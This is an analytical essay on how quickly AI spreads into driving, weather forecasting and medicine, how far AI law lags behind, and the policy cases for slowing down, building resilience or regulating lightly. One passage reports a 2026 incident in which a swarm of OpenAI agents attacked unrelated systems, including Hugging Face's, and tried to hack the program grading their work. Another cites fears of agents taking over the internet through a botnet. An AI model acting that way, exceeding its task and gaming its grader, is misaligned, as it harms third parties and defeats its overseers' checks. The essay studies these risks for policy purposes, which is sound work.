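A single unusual crash can also end a business. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

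Regulators approve driverless services area by area. In August 2026, according to Hubbard, California's regulator let Waymo extend its service to Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles. The approval covers 18 counties, up from five in Waymo's previous filing. Waymo said it would open the new areas gradually. Service can also shrink quickly, as it did when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months that spring and summer.

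Each additional rider also needs space in a real car. When the successors to the desert race cars were on the road, a single top-of-the-range laser scanner cost about $75,000. Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut that cost by more than 90%, but it still has to buy, charge, clean and park every vehicle. Its remote staff helped cars about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter, and the cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. Hubbard notes that the fleet may have grown faster than demand. If so, adding cars alone would not have spread the service faster last summer.

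### Hurricane forecasts

Traditional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, which takes a supercomputer. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather. Nvidia's FourCastNet appeared in February 2022, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed within a year. GraphCast could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model into regular operation, three years after FourCastNet.

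The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, 14 months before Google DeepMind's hurricane model appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks it among its best tools. Weather forecasts in general used to take about ten years to improve by one day in this way.

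The model has also predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compared the two for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's path errors were up to 30% smaller five days ahead, and it predicted storm strength about as well. Early September is only about halfway through the season, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to go wrong together, so this result rests on fewer independent cases than it seems to.

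Several things made adoption quick. Developers could download a free archive of hourly weather going back to 1940, train a model on most of it and test the model on the remaining years. They could then check each new forecast against the actual weather within days, at no charge. The center's forecasters already compared many models before each forecast, so they could add DeepMind's without changing the warning system. The new models also start from the same description of current conditions as the old ones, which relies on existing satellites, balloons and weather stations.

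Forecasters still write the official forecast, so an implausible prediction from the model need not lead to a misguided evacuation order. But if the model remains more accurate than the official forecast, forecasters could do better by relying on it more. They have reason to hesitate, because a model trained on past storms may do worst on one unlike any of them.

Weather forecasting has adopted new methods quickly before. John von Neumann and colleagues produced the first weather forecasts by computer in 1950, and the Swedish and American weather services were issuing them routinely by 1955. Cutting the wait from five years to three is a real improvement, but a small one over seven decades, and two cases are too few to establish a trend.

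### What makes a field fast or slow

The table compares the cases on four conditions.

| | Cost of an error | Feedback | New equipment | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane models | Low while forecasters can overrule them | Days | Very little | The forecasting agency |
| Scan-reading software | Moderate if a doctor checks the result | Days to years | Some, to connect it to hospital systems | Regulator, hospital and insurer |
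| Driverless cars | A death | Months for minor collisions, years for deaths | A car for every few riders | State regulators, sometimes several |
| AI-designed drugs | Harm to many patients | A year per patient in rentosertib's Phase III | Very little for a pill | Regulator, ethics boards and insurers |

Four cases are too few to weigh each condition exactly, but they rule out some simple explanations. Drugs take longest even though a pill needs no new equipment in the clinic, so equipment can't be the only cause of delay. Scan-reading software is approved but still has few users, so faster approval would not be enough by itself. The COVID-19 vaccine got through strict regulators in under a year, partly because infections supplied the evidence so quickly. Slow feedback seems to be the hardest obstacle to remove where mistakes can kill.

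More capable AI helps with some of these conditions more than others. It can make errors rarer, and it may help researchers find an early measurement, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts how a patient will do a year later. Regulators would then have to accept that measurement, and proving it reliable takes separate trials. Better AI does less to lower the price of a vehicle or reduce the number of agencies that must approve it.

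Programming resembles hurricane forecasting on all four conditions. Tests run in seconds, an engineer can reject a bad change, the computers are already in place, and the employer decides whether to adopt the tool. Much of the evidence for a shrinking wait comes from programming, so it is a poor guide to how long a drug or a self-driving car will take to reach the public.

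## How far behind is governance, and what can it do about it?

The European Union took more than five years to get from a draft AI law to the power to fine developers of the most capable models. California took about one year for a lighter law. Models improved greatly during both periods, but the way people used them changed much more slowly, so rules about using AI are less out of date than rules about building it.

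### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Larry Downes, a writer on technology and law, gave the best-known description of the pacing problem in 2009, when he wrote that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant attributed the problem both to laws being written for the technology of their day and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower. The problem therefore predates large language models.

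David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but nobody knows then what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and firms have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. He advised expecting mistakes and preferring choices that are easy to reverse.

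AI illustrates both halves of the dilemma. The EU's April 2021 draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the GPT series, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. And once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview convinced Amodei that it was time for binding rules. Amodei also judged that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology, and METR's time horizon now grows about tenfold in a year.

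### From proposal to enforcement

The EU dates in the table reflect a 2026 amendment and come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and from Data Protection Report (2026). High-risk systems are those used for tasks such as hiring, lending and policing, or as safety components in products.

| Rules | Proposed | Signed | Enforceable | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
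| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 63 months |
| EU AI Act, standalone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 87 months |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
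| Illinois, SB 315 (independent audits) | By early 2026 | July 2026 | 2028 | About 2 years |

The state laws were faster partly because they require less. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, and New York's law is similar. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which takes effect after the law's other requirements.

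The EU's powers are much stronger. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the European Commission explains that developers of the most advanced models had to follow the rules for a year before it could enforce them.

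As with research results, the length of the wait depends on where the count starts. SB 53 began as a narrower bill, and its sponsor added the transparency rules in July 2025. California took 23 months instead of 12 if the count starts with SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill from February 2024 that the governor vetoed that September. The EU took 44 months if the count starts with ChatGPT's launch. The table includes only laws that passed, so it leaves out the slowest cases, such as American federal rules for frontier models, which were still at the proposal stage in November 2026.

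### Why "500 times behind" is misleading

At seven months per doubling, the length of task that AI can finish doubled nine times in the 63 months between the EU's proposal and the start of enforcement, growing about 500-fold. This estimate is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the doubling time were 4.3 months from the start of 2023, the growth would be nearly 8,000-fold.

Neither number measures how far the law has fallen behind, because task length doesn't measure risk. A model that can do a 40-hour programming job isn't 40 times as dangerous as one that can do a one-hour job. The danger depends on which abilities a model has, who can use it and what safeguards are in place. The danger can also rise suddenly. The jump in models' hacking ability in spring 2026 mattered more to governments than several earlier doublings in task length had.

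Many laws also regulate what people do with AI, and use grows slowly. The amendment postponed the EU's rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months. Over that period, the time horizon would grow about 22-fold at its recent pace. The share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI would grow about 1.4-fold if it keeps rising as it did between 2024 and 2026. For a rule about hiring software, the growth in use is the better guide to the harm the delay could do, although use in hiring could grow faster than the average.

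Older laws cover part of the gap. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority used a privacy law that the EU had adopted in 2016 to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. The US government took three days to restrict Claude Fable 5. Governments can evidently act within days when they have a broad power and are willing to use it, though the restriction on Fable 5 was so blunt that every customer lost access to the model.

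The large multiples are most relevant to activity inside AI companies before a release. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so many of its duties may not apply to models that companies keep for internal use. Slow public adoption gives legislators no extra time to address that internal use.

### How a compute threshold ages

Legislators have to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate, and most use training compute as the measure because developers know it before training ends. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

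A fixed compute threshold goes wrong in two opposite ways. First, it covers more and more ordinary models as developers spend more and chips improve. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training run of November 2026 used about 400 times as much compute as the EU's threshold. A model just above the threshold would have been among the best in the world in early 2023 but is now far behind the frontier.

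Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute. If a capability takes C₀ operations when legislators set the threshold, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C = C₀ · g^(−t)

The table shows the result as a share of the original threshold, for three of the efficiency estimates discussed earlier.

| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
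|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 63% | 39% | 24% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 10 times | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Even on the lowest estimate, after one year a developer could build a model as capable as those the legislators had in mind and still stay under the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the ordinary models but also more of the capable ones, and lowering it would cover more of both. California's governor made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

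California and New York also impose the heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small companies from the cost of compliance, but a small company that copies a stronger model's abilities cheaply would escape those duties too.

### Rules that can change with the technology

Legislators can instead tie duties to what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a company policy and not a law, already works this way. One of its thresholds applies when AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. The weakness is measurement, because Anthropic's own estimate was close to that threshold and outsiders can't check the estimate.

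Amodei proposes combining the two approaches. Training compute would determine which models a qualified third party must test, and the tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release only if the results were unacceptable. If the compute threshold were somewhat too low, developers would face unnecessary tests rather than bans, so legislators could set it cautiously.

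Delegated rule-making lets an agency fill in or update the details without a new law. The European Commission can change the compute threshold this way, and it can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. The EU also left it to a code of practice to spell out what the duties for general-purpose models mean in practice, and most of the relevant developers have signed it.

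The high-risk rules show how delegation can fail. They depended on technical standards that a committee had not finished, so the EU had to postpone the rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the change on 19 November 2025. The law firm Garrigues notes that the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. Eight months from proposal to publication is fast for a European law, but companies had spent most of that time unsure which date to prepare for.

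Governments can receive incident reports much faster than they can write new rules. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Britain plans to require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The main difficulty is deciding which incidents count. California's definition mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a serious near miss might not qualify. Aviation authorities have collected reports of near misses for decades.

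The most discussed AI incident of 2026 was a near miss of this kind. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, including some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. METR published an investigation in August, and by September the incident was one of Amodei's two main arguments for slowing down. A near miss can therefore change the debate within weeks, provided outsiders learn of it.

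Governments also need to know how much AI is speeding up its own development, which they can't learn from public products. In a letter of 29 November 2026, the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute used AI companies' own figures to brief the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two of these figures. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research, and OpenAI estimated that its research agents' use in September was worth roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. On 30 November, Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI.

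The two figures measure different things, so they can't show which company is further ahead. These disclosures are also voluntary, and a company might stop publishing a figure that seems likely to bring new rules. California does require large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Legislators could add a short list of standard measures to that requirement, such as the amount of compute that agents use for research.

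Evaluators placed inside a company can check such figures. Anthropic now gives METR staff access similar to an employee's and can't veto their reports, but it can redact confidential details, as it did in METR's November assessment. A law could require companies to give the unredacted report to a government agency, which would inform the government without making trade secrets public.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but bank supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Giving evaluators access is similarly of little use unless someone has the authority and the will to act on what they find.

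Review dates written into a law force legislators to revisit it. From 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including the compute threshold, though the legislature can ignore the advice. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a full review by August 2029 and then every four years. Four years is almost seven doublings at seven months each, so a yearly review suits technical definitions better.

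Slow institutions can delay AI's benefits as well as its risks. Amodei worries that new drug candidates will overload regulators, and suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. If the predictions later met that standard, companies could use them without waiting years for a new policy.

### The case for slowing down

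According to Semafor, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case it became necessary. By September Amodei wanted to use those tools, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

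The argument rests on two observations. The first is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that agents in the incident at OpenAI pursued a goal in ways nobody had asked for. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

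A slowdown helps only if researchers can use the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk because today's models can deceive and cheat. The AI Security Institute's letter supports part of his argument, saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend.

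How much time would a slower pace buy? Suppose that danger arrives when the time horizon reaches some fixed length, n doublings away, and that an agreement lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven. The extra time is then

n × (7 − 3.6) = 3.4n months

If the danger is six to twelve months away at today's pace, n is between 1.7 and 3.3 doublings, and the agreement delays the danger by about six to eleven months. A two-year delay would require seven doublings, so the danger would have to be more than two years away at today's pace. A slowdown therefore helps most when the evidence for it is weakest, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

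Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with a speed limit that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but barely argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's company also has a commercial interest in limiting everyone's pace, since this could protect the companies already in front. His argument may still be right, but that interest is a good reason to have someone else set and check the limits.

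Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, which Britain will promote as president of the G20 in 2027, has four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. None of these would directly slow development, but an agreement could do so in practice if developers had to prove they can control a model before continuing its development.

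The case for slowing down depends on the claim that AI capability is growing very fast, and especially on the possibility that AI research will make it grow faster still. It does not require rapid adoption, because a dangerous model could do harm from inside the company that built it even if most offices never used it.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they advise building resilience, meaning the ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. They would strengthen defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and web browsers, which can block a fraudulent message whether a person or any AI model wrote it. Safeguards inside one model don't stop messages written by another.

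They also oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They argue that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that if everyone depends on two or three models, a single flaw can affect everyone at once. The speed at which open-weight models catch up supports their point about enforcement. Better defences, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government would be useful under almost any forecast, so governments can fund them without first settling whether AI progress is exponential. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

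This position depends on AI not shortening the time from research to real-world use, or at least on adoption remaining slow. The evidence for that is good for most office work but much weaker for cyberattacks, because a criminal group needs no new procedures, training budget or committee approval. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell security products, but the warning fits the evidence on AI's hacking ability.

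Slow adoption can make matters worse. A hospital that takes three years to install new software will also take three years to install better defences, while its attackers can switch models in an afternoon. Resilience works best when defenders get a head start and can use it. They got one with Mythos Preview, but developers fixed the flaws too slowly for it to be enough.

### The case for light regulation

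The US administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised this approach at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Six companies signed a voluntary accord that day. Its commitments include internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives a less flattering summary: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

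The best argument for this approach is that regulators know too little to write good rules. The EU's experience supports this argument. Legislators left general-purpose models out of their first draft, set a compute threshold that was outdated within two or three years, and then postponed the high-risk rules days before they were due to apply. A voluntary accord is easy to revise, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding. Starting with an experiment and turning the parts that work into law is close to what Collingridge recommended.

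The other argument is competition with China. At the UN in September, President Trump promised to resist attempts to restrict AI, hours before Burnham called for global standards. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* links this resistance to the fear of falling behind Asian rivals. In early December, the best open-weight Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American models. If American companies slowed to a seven-month doubling time while Chinese companies kept to 3.6 months, that lead would disappear in about six months.

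The calculation assumes that Chinese developers could keep up their pace on their own. They partly depend on American chips and the outputs of American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them too. The calculation also treats the lead as the only goal, but building an unsafe model three months before a rival is a poor way to protect the country.

This position depends on the first part of the exponential claim more than it may appear to, because a short delay does serious harm only if progress is fast. It also assumes that the risks will grow slowly enough for companies to manage, or become visible early enough for governments to respond. That assumption becomes weaker the faster capability grows. The fastest law in the table took a year, so a government that waits for clear evidence of harm should expect the models to have improved about tenfold on METR's measure before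 its rules apply. Voluntary promises can cover that year only if companies keep them when they become expensive, and the accord has no obvious penalty for a company that doesn't.

### The encryption findings of 2026

Encryption shows which parts of the response are fast and which are slow. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Governments have been preparing for years to replace the ones that a large quantum computer could solve. An AI that discovers a new attack poses the same kind of threat with much less warning.

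The first public sign came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running it on a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check because, even with a machine-checked proof, an expert has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

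On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

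On 2 December, before the public announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed the discovery after a US briefing. Separate Anthropic results on the mathematics behind the newer standards came out on 30 November. NIST, the US standards agency, assessed them and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

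The agencies needed no new law for any of this. They already had the expertise, the authority and a replacement to recommend. But NIST had started looking for that replacement in 2016 and didn't publish the first standards until August 2024. In 2025 Britain's agency set 2035 as the date for completing the switch. The slow retirement of SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that data has not changed, suggests why the agency allowed ten years. Researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST's date for retiring it completely is the end of 2030.

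An organisation has to find every place it uses the old algorithms, including in equipment that other companies built. Some of that equipment, such as payment terminals and industrial controllers, may need new hardware. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can rely on it. Where a few companies control the software at both ends, the change can be much faster. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of its traffic from human users already used encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

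The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether a switch is fast enough. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break it. Some secrets will leak if

x + y > z

The delay in switching matters even before an attack exists, because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. If a hospital needs to keep records secret for 20 years and takes five years to switch, the old encryption has to last 25 years. AI can suddenly shorten the time until that encryption is broken. The hospital can't change how long its records must stay secret, so it can only switch faster, and a warning from an agency helps only if someone then does the work. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, but most organisations have older equipment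 and fewer engineers.

Green argued in July that if AI had to become good at breaking codes, there was no better time than the middle of a planned replacement of encryption (quoted in Willison, 2026). Organisations that are already changing their encryption can make the next change easier by building systems in which an engineer can swap one algorithm for another without replacing everything around it.
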